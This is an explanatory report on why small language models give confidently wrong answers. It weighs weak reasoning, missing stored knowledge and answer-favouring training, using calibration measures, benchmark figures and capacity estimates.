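# Why Small Language Models Confidently Make Up Answers

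## What counts as a confident fabrication, and three explanations of it

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and starts again. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a small language model here means one with up to about 10 billion of them. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses the same limit and notes that such models often run on phones and embedded devices, where a wrong answer can take effect before anyone checks it. Small models often fail on questions that need several steps, and *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) notes that an early mistake on such a question carries through to the final reply. That reply usually reads just like a correct one. A confident fabrication is a wrong or invented answer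 given with no expression of doubt.

Here are two invented examples of replies from a model of about one billion parameters. Asked where the director of the 1990 film *Whispers* was born, the model answers, "The director of Whispers was born in Toronto, Ontario." This question takes two fact lookups, or hops, from film to director and from director to birthplace. The director is Douglas Jackson, who was born in Montreal, according to a worked example in *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on such questions. Asked for 47 × 86, the model answers 4,062, but the product is 4,042. The multiplication takes several small products, with carries between columns.

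Recorded replies look much the same. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) prints one in which a model was asked where the director of the film *Rough Going* was born. The model had been given the relevant passages and correctly identified the director as Wally Van. It then rechecked the name and gave "Wally Van" as its final answer instead of a birthplace. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the closest of the five to one billion parameters, got 60.8% right. When the larger Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it missed the true product by only 1.1% on average, so a reader who checks only the rough size of the answer won't notice the error.

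Most researchers call such replies "hallucinations", but that term is broader and its definition is less settled. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a model that answers a question when the user wanted a translation, and to a logical error such as deriving x = 3 from 2x = 8. Only the second counts here. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) would exclude an answer that faithfully repeats outdated training data, because it measures hallucination against the text the model has processed, not against the world. This report counts that answer because the user still gets wrong information. A wrong answer accompanied by an honest "I am not certain" does not count, and neither does a refusal. In this report, "refusal" means declining because the model does not know or the question has no answer, not declining on grounds of harm.

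### How the models work and how developers train them

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or groups of digits. This division matters for exact tasks such as counting letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as something like D/EEP/SEE/K. Asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the answer right by first writing out the letters one at a time. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is trained to write a long one before it answers. Numbers raise the same problem. Llama 3 puts up to three digits in one token, whereas Qwen models give each digit its own token.

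Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. It learns nearly all of its facts at this stage. The resulting model continues text, and will follow a question with another question as readily as with an answer. Instruction tuning then trains the model further on pairs of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from a check against a known solution or from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Many small models are also trained on the outputs of a larger model, a process called distillation. A small model can pick up the larger model's confident style in this way without picking up all of its facts.

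The sampling temperature, a setting used when the model answers, controls how the choice of each token depends on the probabilities. At temperature 0, the program always takes the likeliest token, so the same question yields the same answer. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Temperatures between 0 and 1 make the likelier tokens even more likely to be chosen. At 0.5, for example, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 69–31.

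### Being wrong and failing to say so

A confident fabrication needs two things to go wrong, and the probability of it splits accordingly:

P(confident fabrication) = P(wrong if it answers) × P(answers without doubt, given that it would be wrong)

"Wrong if it answers" refers to the answer the model would give if it had to give one. The equation is then the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any model and any set of questions and does not assume that the two terms are independent. The error factor is the chance that this answer is wrong, and the silence factor is the chance that the model gives it without warning if it is wrong.

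Something that causes a model to make errors does not necessarily cause it to give them without warning. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that consists of a calculator and a fixed list of questions with their answers, and that outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It knows almost nothing, but it never fabricates. By contrast, a model that is right 95 times in 100 and never refuses has a small error factor but a silence factor of 1, because it gives all five wrong answers without warning.

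Some experimental designs hold one factor fixed. Bolton and colleagues ended each prompt with an equals sign and allowed ten tokens for the reply, which leaves room for little besides a number. Silence is therefore nearly certain, and their accuracy figures measure only the error factor. *PhantomBench* (2026) fixes the error factor at 1 by asking about things that do not exist, so any substantive answer is wrong and models can differ only in silence. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 7.3% of cases and Gemma 3 in 73.3%. Part of that gap may reflect a general readiness to refuse, since the models that declined most often on invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones.

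Models that are equally accurate on ordinary questions can also differ in how often they answer wrongly instead of abstaining. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, found that 38.80% of answers from both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched the facts. Yet Llama gave false descriptions for 30.00% of the questions and Gemma for 58.67%, because Llama declined far more of the questions it didn't get right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 specialist questions to 36 models and found that accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the tendency to answer wrongly instead of abstaining did not reliably fall.

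Giving a model the option to refuse does not by itself lower the silence factor much. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with four options and once with "I don't know" as a fifth. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general test, Qwen3-4B switched only two of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 others to a different substantive option. Its answers to those questions were plainly unstable, but it hardly ever switched to refusing.

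### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confidence" covers three quantities in this literature, and they can disagree about the same answer.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. A common summary is token entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate for the next token. H is close to zero if one candidate has nearly all the probability, and 1 bit if two candidates split it evenly. For longer answers, researchers average H over the tokens.

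Another signal is agreement between samples. The experimenter asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero, groups the answers by meaning, and applies the same formula to the shares of the groups to get the semantic entropy. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) gives an example using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a four-option question whose right answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which form four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is 1.92 bits, compared with 0 for full agreement and 2.32 for five different answers. Mudgal reports a token entropy of zero for the same question. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they were measured with different settings, because a model that put almost all its weight on D should hardly ever have produced another letter. The example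 therefore illustrates the calculation better than it shows that the signals diverge. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is correct. In the same tests, Gemma3-1B gave consistent answers even where they were wrong.

An ordinary user sees only the confidence that a model states in words, such as a percentage or a hedge like "probably". These statements do not always behave like probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected confidence ratings for each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The ratings should add up to 100%, but the totals ran from roughly 198% to 315% when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when the answer came from the user.

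The silence factor concerns what the model says in its reply. A model can therefore have a high silence factor even when its token probabilities or repeated samples would have revealed the mistake. In that case, the signal exists but the reply doesn't reflect it. If none of the three signals separates right answers from wrong ones, encouraging the model to refuse won't help it choose the right questions to refuse.

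One of the two ways researchers grade a confidence signal is by its calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses a simpler, related measure. Each model estimated its chance of success before any work began on a set of computer-terminal tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's average estimate exceeded its actual success rate by 38 percentage points, compared with 13 points for the stronger GLM-5.2.

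Error detection depends only on whether right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, and this ranking is what matters most for refusal. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can be perfect at either calibration or error detection and still be bad at the other. Suppose a model is right on 30% of questions. If it gives every answer 30% confidence, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. If it gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, it is extremely overconfident, but its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off between the two values would catch every mistake.

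Ranking answers by confidence can fail badly. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) ranked small models' answers on a multilingual reasoning test this way. Among the most confident fifth, 63% of Qwen3's answers were still wrong, as were 77% of Gemma 3's and 86% of Llama 3.2's.

### One set of answers, four error rates

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 30 correctly and 60 wrongly, all without hedging, and refuses 10. Its accuracy is 30% and its refusal rate is 10%, but its "hallucination rate" depends on how hallucination is defined.

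Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 60 wrong and refuses to answer 10. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the wrong answers by all questions, which gives 60%. Bang and colleagues divide by the 90 questions the model attempted, which gives 67%. Jackson and colleagues divide by the 70 questions the model did not get fully right, which gives 86%, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care assistants, does much the same. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals the same label as hallucinations, which would give 70%, though refusals were rare in its data.

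The choice of rate can reverse a comparison. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of them and got 9% right, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 14% and got 13% right. Readers can calculate the other rates from the published figures.

| What the rate divides | Worked example | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 8% | 73% |
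| Wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 67% | 48% | 85% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 86% | 9% | 84% |
| Wrong answers and refusals ÷ all questions | 70% | 91% | 87% |

Llama's rate on the same set of answers ranges from 8% to 91%, depending on the count used. Llama looks far more reliable than Qwen on the first three counts and slightly worse on the last. The instructions given to the model also matter. Jackson and colleagues told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, and a test without that sentence may well produce fewer refusals.

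The probability of a confident fabrication is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which is 60% in the example. The other rates are not quite the factors of the equation, because nobody knows what the model would have answered to the ten questions it refused. If all ten answers would have been wrong, the error factor is 70% and the silence factor is 60 out of 70, or 86%. If all ten would have been right, the error factor is 60% and the silence factor is 100%, because the model refused none of the questions it would have got wrong. The product is 60% in both cases, so separating the factors takes a second run in which the model has to answer. The two-prompt design of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal includes such a run. Their "composite risk" counts a refusal as a failure whenever the model had the right answer in the run without the extra option.

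### Three explanations

Of the three explanations, weak reasoning and missing knowledge mainly address why the answer is wrong. The third, training to answer, addresses why the model gives it anyway, and is compatible with either of the others. The dispute gets sharper when someone claims that better reasoning would also make a model more willing to refuse, because that claim uses weak reasoning to explain both the error and the failure to refuse.

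The weak-reasoning explanation is that the model has the facts, or can do each step singly, but fails to combine them, and that it overlooks its mistakes for the same reason. If so, supplying the facts should help little, and having the model write out more steps should help a lot. Rewarding refusals should make the model refuse the wrong questions as long as its reasoning stays poor. The usual evidence is the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of cases in which a model gets both single hops right but their combination wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the linking fact, such as the name of the director, was present inside the network but the later layers often did not use it. The *Rough Going* reply is at least consistent with this explanation, because the passages were there and the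 model still did not answer the question.

One explanation is missing knowledge. The facts are absent from the model's parameters, or training left too faint a trace of them, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. If so, supplying the facts should remove most errors, more reasoning steps should remove very few, and rewarding refusals should work only as far as the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), extra thinking cannot raise accuracy above a ceiling that depends on how much information the model holds about the answer. The share of questions answered wrongly is therefore at least the share answered minus that ceiling. If the ceiling is 20% and the model answers 90% of questions, it answers at least 70% of all questions wrongly, however long its chain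 of thought. This explanation fits errors about birthplaces better than errors in multiplication, since a model that knows the single-digit times tables and the rules for carrying has all the facts it needs to compute 47 × 86.

One possible explanation is that developers have trained the model to answer whether or not it has the relevant facts, partly because the usual grading gives "I don't know" no more credit than a mistake. If so, giving the model facts and more reasoning steps should reduce the number of wrong answers but leave the remaining ones sounding just as confident. Rewarding refusals should turn many of the wrong answers into refusals without adding to the model's facts or improving its reasoning.

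## The case that weak reasoning causes the errors

If a model gets each step of a question right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets five steps right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). At 90%, it does so only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A small model can therefore look nearly as good as a large one on single steps and do much worse on questions that need several. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to s, which is ln s / ln p. The chance falls to 50% after about 7 steps at 90% accuracy and about 69 steps at 99%.

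Real steps are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate accuracy. It underestimates accuracy if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the questions and 80% of steps right on the other half. It averages 90% per step, so the formula predicts that it will complete 59% of five-step questions, but it completes about 66%. A model that corrects an early mistake also does better than the formula predicts.

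Sinha and colleagues found errors in a task that required no planning and no recall of facts. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing any intermediate steps. The researchers judged each turn against the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake did not count twice. All the models with 8 billion parameters or more were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task continued. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

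Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text, and part came from the mistakes themselves. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped, and it dropped further the more errors they planted. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Chain-of-thought prompting did not prevent this in ordinary models, but the planted errors did not affect Qwen3 reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues call all this a failure of execution rather than of reasoning. Here it counts as weak reasoning, because reasoning capacity includes carrying out a series of steps that the model can handle one at a time.

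*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) tests whether a model's errors on two problems stay independent when the problems are joined. It links two school-level word problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second, then compares accuracy on the pair with the product of the accuracies on each problem alone. A model that scores 80% on each should score 64% on the pair, and a lower score means that joining the problems itself causes errors. Cheaper models did about as well as expensive ones from the same family on single problems, but much worse on the pairs. A similar shortfall on factual questions is called the compositionality gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters got at least 19 of 20 right on each step alone, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 questions that combined the steps.

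### Solving the steps but not the problem

A stricter test gives the model the correct result of every intermediate step. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate goals. It then tested six models, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, on each goal separately and on the whole problem. The models tried the whole problem without help, with a list of the goals, and with both the list and the correct intermediate answers. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could reach every goal separately but never solved the whole problem under any of these conditions. Removing apparent grading errors lowers the range to 24–37%. On one problem, Qwen3-8B reached both goals in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers.

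These percentages are a poor guide to how common such failures are in general, because the researchers chose problems on which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had already shown this pattern. The test of the single goals was also lenient. A model passed if it succeeded at least once in eight attempts, so one with a 25% chance per attempt would pass 90% of the time. The researchers did not test the final step separately, since that would have given away the answer. A model that failed despite having every intermediate answer may therefore have been unable to do that last step at all. This was also the most common type of failure in all six models, including the one with 671 billion parameters, so it does not explain why small models in particular go wrong.

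The lists of goals give better evidence that reasoning is the weak point. Wang and colleagues took 38 problems from AIME, an American school competition, that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve. Given the right list of goals without any answers, the model solved 17 of them. With a list from a different problem, it solved 5. Adding the intermediate answers to the right list did not improve the result, and the model solved 15. Qwen3-8B could evidently carry out many of the solutions once it had a plan, although a list of goals may also reveal a method that the model had not learned.

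### Quick answers and step-by-step answers

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately in 15 models. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions twice at temperature 0. The first prompt asked for only a single letter, and the second asked for a long written analysis, with checking and backtracking, before the answer. Yang and colleagues treat accuracy with the first prompt as the contribution of knowledge, and the change in accuracy with the second as the contribution of reasoning.

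They then split that change into gains and losses. The correction rate, r_c, is the share of wrong quick answers that come out right with steps. The overthinking rate, r_o, is the share of right quick answers that come out wrong with steps. If A is the quick accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r_c − A × r_o

The main test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects. Qwen 1.5B got 53.9% right with quick answers. Writing out steps corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers, which added 13.8 points, but made 32.8% of its right answers wrong, which subtracted 17.7 and left its accuracy at 50.0%. Llama 1B lost 52.6% of its right answers and Llama 70B only 7.2%, but the shares of wrong answers they corrected were much closer, at 29.4% and 38.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that small models gain little from reasoning mainly because they lose right answers.

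"Overthinking" is a misleading name because the step-by-step prompt did not include the quick answer, so the model had no earlier answer to overturn. Guessing could account for much of the result. Suppose a model either knows an answer and gets it right both times, or picks one of the four options at random in each run. On average, there is then one lucky right answer for every three wrong quick answers, and the second run gets that question wrong three times out of four. The expected overthinking rate is therefore (1 − A) / 4A, where A is the share of quick answers that are right. The last column of the table lists this rate beside the published results.

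| Model | Quick accuracy | Step-by-step accuracy | Correction rate | Overthinking rate | Overthinking rate expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 50.0% | 29.9% | 32.8% | 21% |
| Qwen 3B | 60.9% | 63.0% | 35.9% | 19.7% | 16% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 81.1% | 33.9% | 6.8% | 6% |
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% | 46% |
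| Llama 3B | 52.4% | 55.9% | 35.9% | 25.9% | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 65.7% | 40.0% | 17.3% | 16% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 6% |
| Gemma 2B | 53.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 22% |

Models don't pick at random, but the observed rates stay close to those expected from random guessing. Llama 1B has more lucky answers to lose than Llama 70B, which could explain most of the difference between them. Qwen 1.5B is the clearest exception. Its overthinking rate is 11 points above the expected rate, and its overall accuracy fell, which fresh guessing would not cause on average. Written steps seem to have harmed that model, but the safer conclusion for Llama 1B is that they made almost no difference.

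The published table also contains errors. For QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, it lists corrections and losses of 10.0 points each, which would cancel out, but the model's accuracy rises by 7.9 points. The rates in the same row imply 12.2 and 4.3, which do give 7.9. For Llama 1B, the table lists 17.9 points gained and 17.3 lost, while the rates imply 19.1 and 18.5. Both pairs give a net gain of 0.6, but the table lists 0.1. The QwQ error does not affect the small models, but the Llama 1B error means that the 52.6% for that model may not be exact.

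The overall scores hide large differences between subjects. With written steps, Qwen 1.5B gained 22.3 points in mathematics and lost 12.4 in political science. Mathematics makes up less than 8% of MMLU, so the gain barely affects the overall score. Across all 15 models, the average change was +19.0 points in mathematics, +11.5 in physics and −3.0 in political science. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore do some useful reasoning, and written steps help it most when the question supplies much of the information it needs. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses in other subjects to missing knowledge, which steps cannot replace and which leaves room for new mistakes. If they are right, weak reasoning explains mathematical errors better than factual ones.

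One weakness of the method is that a quick answer does not depend only on knowledge. One of the paper's sample questions asks in how many ways ten professors can each teach two of twenty courses. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answer, 20!/2¹⁰. If it picks the right letter at once, it has done some computation internally, ruled out the other options or been lucky. Llama 3B got 41% of the elementary mathematics questions right with a single letter and 77% with steps. The method counts the whole 41% as knowledge and so understates what reasoning contributes. It overstates that contribution when writing about a topic helps a model to recall a fact, because the gain counts as reasoning. Quick answers were also more easily swayed by misleading hints. When the researchers ended each mathematics question with a hint that a wrong option was correct, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's quick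 accuracy fell from 39% to 8%, while its step-by-step accuracy fell from 62% to 40%.

### Is there a minimum size for reasoning?

In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and concluded that reasoning improves sharply at about 1.6 billion. On 1,221 commonsense questions with five options each, GPT-2 XL (1.54 billion parameters) scored 19.6%, which is about chance, while Stable LM 2 (1.64 billion) scored 43.0%.

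The second test is more useful here because each question states the premises needed for a proof, often about invented things, so missing facts cannot explain a failure. In one example, sterpuses are transparent and Wren is a sterpus, and the model must prove that Wren is transparent. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated both premises and then concluded that Wren is a sterpus. A script compared each model's steps with those of a correct proof. On proofs by contradiction, GPT-2 XL scored 0% and a version of Stable LM 2 tuned for conversation scored 22%.

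These pairs of models differ in much more than size. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, while Stable LM 2 dates from 2024 and its training data included code and mathematics. Other results in the same study also count against a fixed threshold. Hsiao and Dutta suggest that proof by cases needs about 1.1 billion parameters, but OpenELM-270M, a quarter of that size, already scored 41% on it. After further training on 1,620 worked proofs, OpenELM-270M went from 3% to 46% on proofs by contradiction, about twice the score of the tuned Stable LM 2. SmolLM2-135M, however, fell from 3% to 0% after such training. Still, a model far below the supposed threshold can learn to write these proofs, so having few parameters does not alone explain a low score.

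### Are the written steps sound?

A model can also reason badly and still get the right answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that, asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2 but writes the correct answer, 12. The study covers 10,734 written solutions by Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B to school mathematics problems, multi-hop questions and science questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the solutions with right answers contained flawed steps. The highest figure for a single test was 83.8%, for Qwen on the multi-hop questions.

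Other language models scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani called a solution flawed if its average was below 0.8. A single step scored 0 is therefore enough to make a four-step solution flawed, but not a five-step one. The paper describes the judging inconsistently. Its main text names GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Flash as the judges. Its supplement names DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and prints a yes-or-no question about whether the context given to the judge fully supports the step. By that standard, a true step that relied on outside knowledge could fail. The 50–69% range is best read as a rough estimate.

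Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. In solutions written without any special help, 60.3% of the flaws were calculation errors, a category that included misapplied facts. Another 25.2% were invented information, and 14.3% were invalid inferences. *SymDiag* (2026), which checks solutions with symbolic methods, also found frequent arithmetic errors in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, along with missing premises. But Advani's main figure covers only right answers, so it is not evidence that flawed steps cause wrong answers. A model that regularly reaches the right answer after bad steps may not be relying on those steps.

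The evidence on still smaller models is weaker. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-0.6B write steps from a question to its answer and then from the answer back to the question. They report 15% consistency between the two, but this figure measures how many words the two texts share, so two sound explanations in different words would also score low.

The study's other main result is a transitivity score of 32.2%, which depends on how often a later step starts from what an earlier step ended with. The score counts every pair of steps, although in an orderly chain only neighbouring steps connect. A flawless chain of six steps has 5 connected pairs out of 15. Even with the bonus the formula adds for shared names, it would score only about 42%, so 32.2% is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems. The abstract also reports accuracy of over 70%, but a results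 table shows that only 1.1% of the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones. None of these measures tests whether a step is true, and the study adds little to the case.

### Weak reasoning and the missing doubt

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the error factor and doesn't explain the silence factor. The best reply is that a model also needs reasoning to detect its own mistakes. To detect that 4,062 is the wrong answer to 47 × 86, it has to redo the multiplication or find a check that exposes the error. Checking the last digit doesn't help, because the correct product, 4,042, also ends in 2.

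Several results support this reply. Advani asked models to criticise their solutions or verify each step, and these prompts made the steps worse in 78% of the combinations tested. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the rate of missed errors in proofs was on average 13.3 percentage points higher for models classed as small than for the leading models, while the rates of false alarms differed by only 1.1 points. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that models are better at recognising correct answers when the problems are easier, and that reasoning models also catch more errors on easier problems. Models may therefore be worst at detecting mistakes on the questions they most often get wrong.

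Small models can nevertheless find more errors than they report when given an ordinary prompt. In the study of proofs, the strictest single prompt exposed 108 of 140 errors, and a set of 12 varied prompts let even small models find errors reliably. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task. This fits the view that checking is a form of reasoning, but it also means that size alone does not determine how well a model can check.

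The reply also only partly explains why small models don't warn that an answer may be wrong. Poor checking makes it harder for a model to detect its errors, but a model that gets 59% of five-step questions right could still give a calibrated warning by attaching 59% confidence to every answer to such questions.

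## The case that missing knowledge causes the errors

A model can work out 47 × 86 from a few rules, but it must have stored Douglas Jackson's birthplace to recall it. According to the missing-knowledge explanation, small models lack such facts far more often than large ones because they have less room to store them and hold the rarer ones too weakly to recall them every time.

### How many facts fit in a small model?

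Measuring how much a model stores requires facts whose information content is known exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun. Recording one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits, so a birth city chosen from 200 takes about 7.6 bits. One person's details take 47.6 bits in total.

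They then trained models of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on up to 10 million of these biographies. They used the probability that a model gave to each correct name and detail to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The number of layers and their width made little difference.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or about 42 million biographies, not counting the names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the total is close to 14 billion, the model has room for about a seventh of that knowledge. They based their estimate on a count of 20.5 billion words and did not measure how many facts the words contain.

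The 2-bit figure also holds only if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, though the wording can vary. Capacity falls when facts appear less often, when most of the training text is useless, or when the developer compresses the finished model to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. Compressing it to 8 bits barely reduces capacity. The table applies the published ratios to a model with 1 billion parameters.

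| Training conditions | Bits stored per parameter | Capacity at 1 billion parameters | Equivalent in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 billion bits | 42 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 billion bits | 21 million |
| Compressed to 4 bits per parameter after training | 0.7 | 700 million bits | 15 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times, with seven tokens of junk for every useful one | 0.05 | 50 million bits | 1 million |

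The last row is probably the most relevant to a model trained on web text, although the junk in the experiment was artificial too. When the researchers put a special token in front of all the useful text, capacity fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20.

Later estimates are similar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. On their six largest sets, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

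They nevertheless dispute that the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Their objection is about the parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. A model that memorised 49,920 facts needed only 4,617 of these parameters, or about 150 bits per parameter. But every person or place in the data had its own token, so the table grew with the facts and made up 99% of the model. Ordinary models have a fixed set of tokens and spell many names with several of them, so they may need more parameters outside the table to store the same facts.

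Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, they calculated that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters outside the embedding table, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts. If capacity grows in proportion to size, a model with 1 billion such parameters could hold about a thousandth of it. Basareh and colleagues object that recall in that study was still improving at up to 1,000 passes, so longer training would have produced a higher capacity. Lu and colleagues also found that frequent facts take priority and that later facts can overwrite earlier ones, which affects rare facts most. A small model's gaps should therefore be mostly in obscure subjects.

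### Facts that appear only once

A model can lack a fact even when it has room to store it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model will make up arbitrary facts at a certain rate even if its training text contains no errors. These are facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, that the model can't infer from anything else in its training data.

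Here, a model is "calibrated" if, whenever it writes each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements also have an average probability of z in real text. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model writes a statement, rather than how confident it is in an answer.

The proof starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics. By this estimate, the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once is close to the chance that a new document will state a fact absent from the training data. If that share is 20%, about 20% of new documents will state an unseen fact, so a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to fabrications.

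The simplest version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

fabrication rate ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and C is the miscalibration, from 0 to 1. The ratio of true statements to false ones is at most e⁻ˢ.

Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, and false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. With δ = 0.01, M is 0.2, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is about 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model will fabricate at least 19% of its statements. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum falls to about 4%, and above 0.2 the bound no longer rules out a model that never fabricates.

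The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also makes a more demanding assumption, that after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing. Without the part about expected probability, the available bound multiplies the third term by n. In the example, this raises the term from 0.0003 to 300, which makes the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) also points out this weakness. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients to the relationship between singletons, miscalibration and fabrication, but the coefficients varied so much with model type, capacity and data that the study claims only a qualitative relationship.

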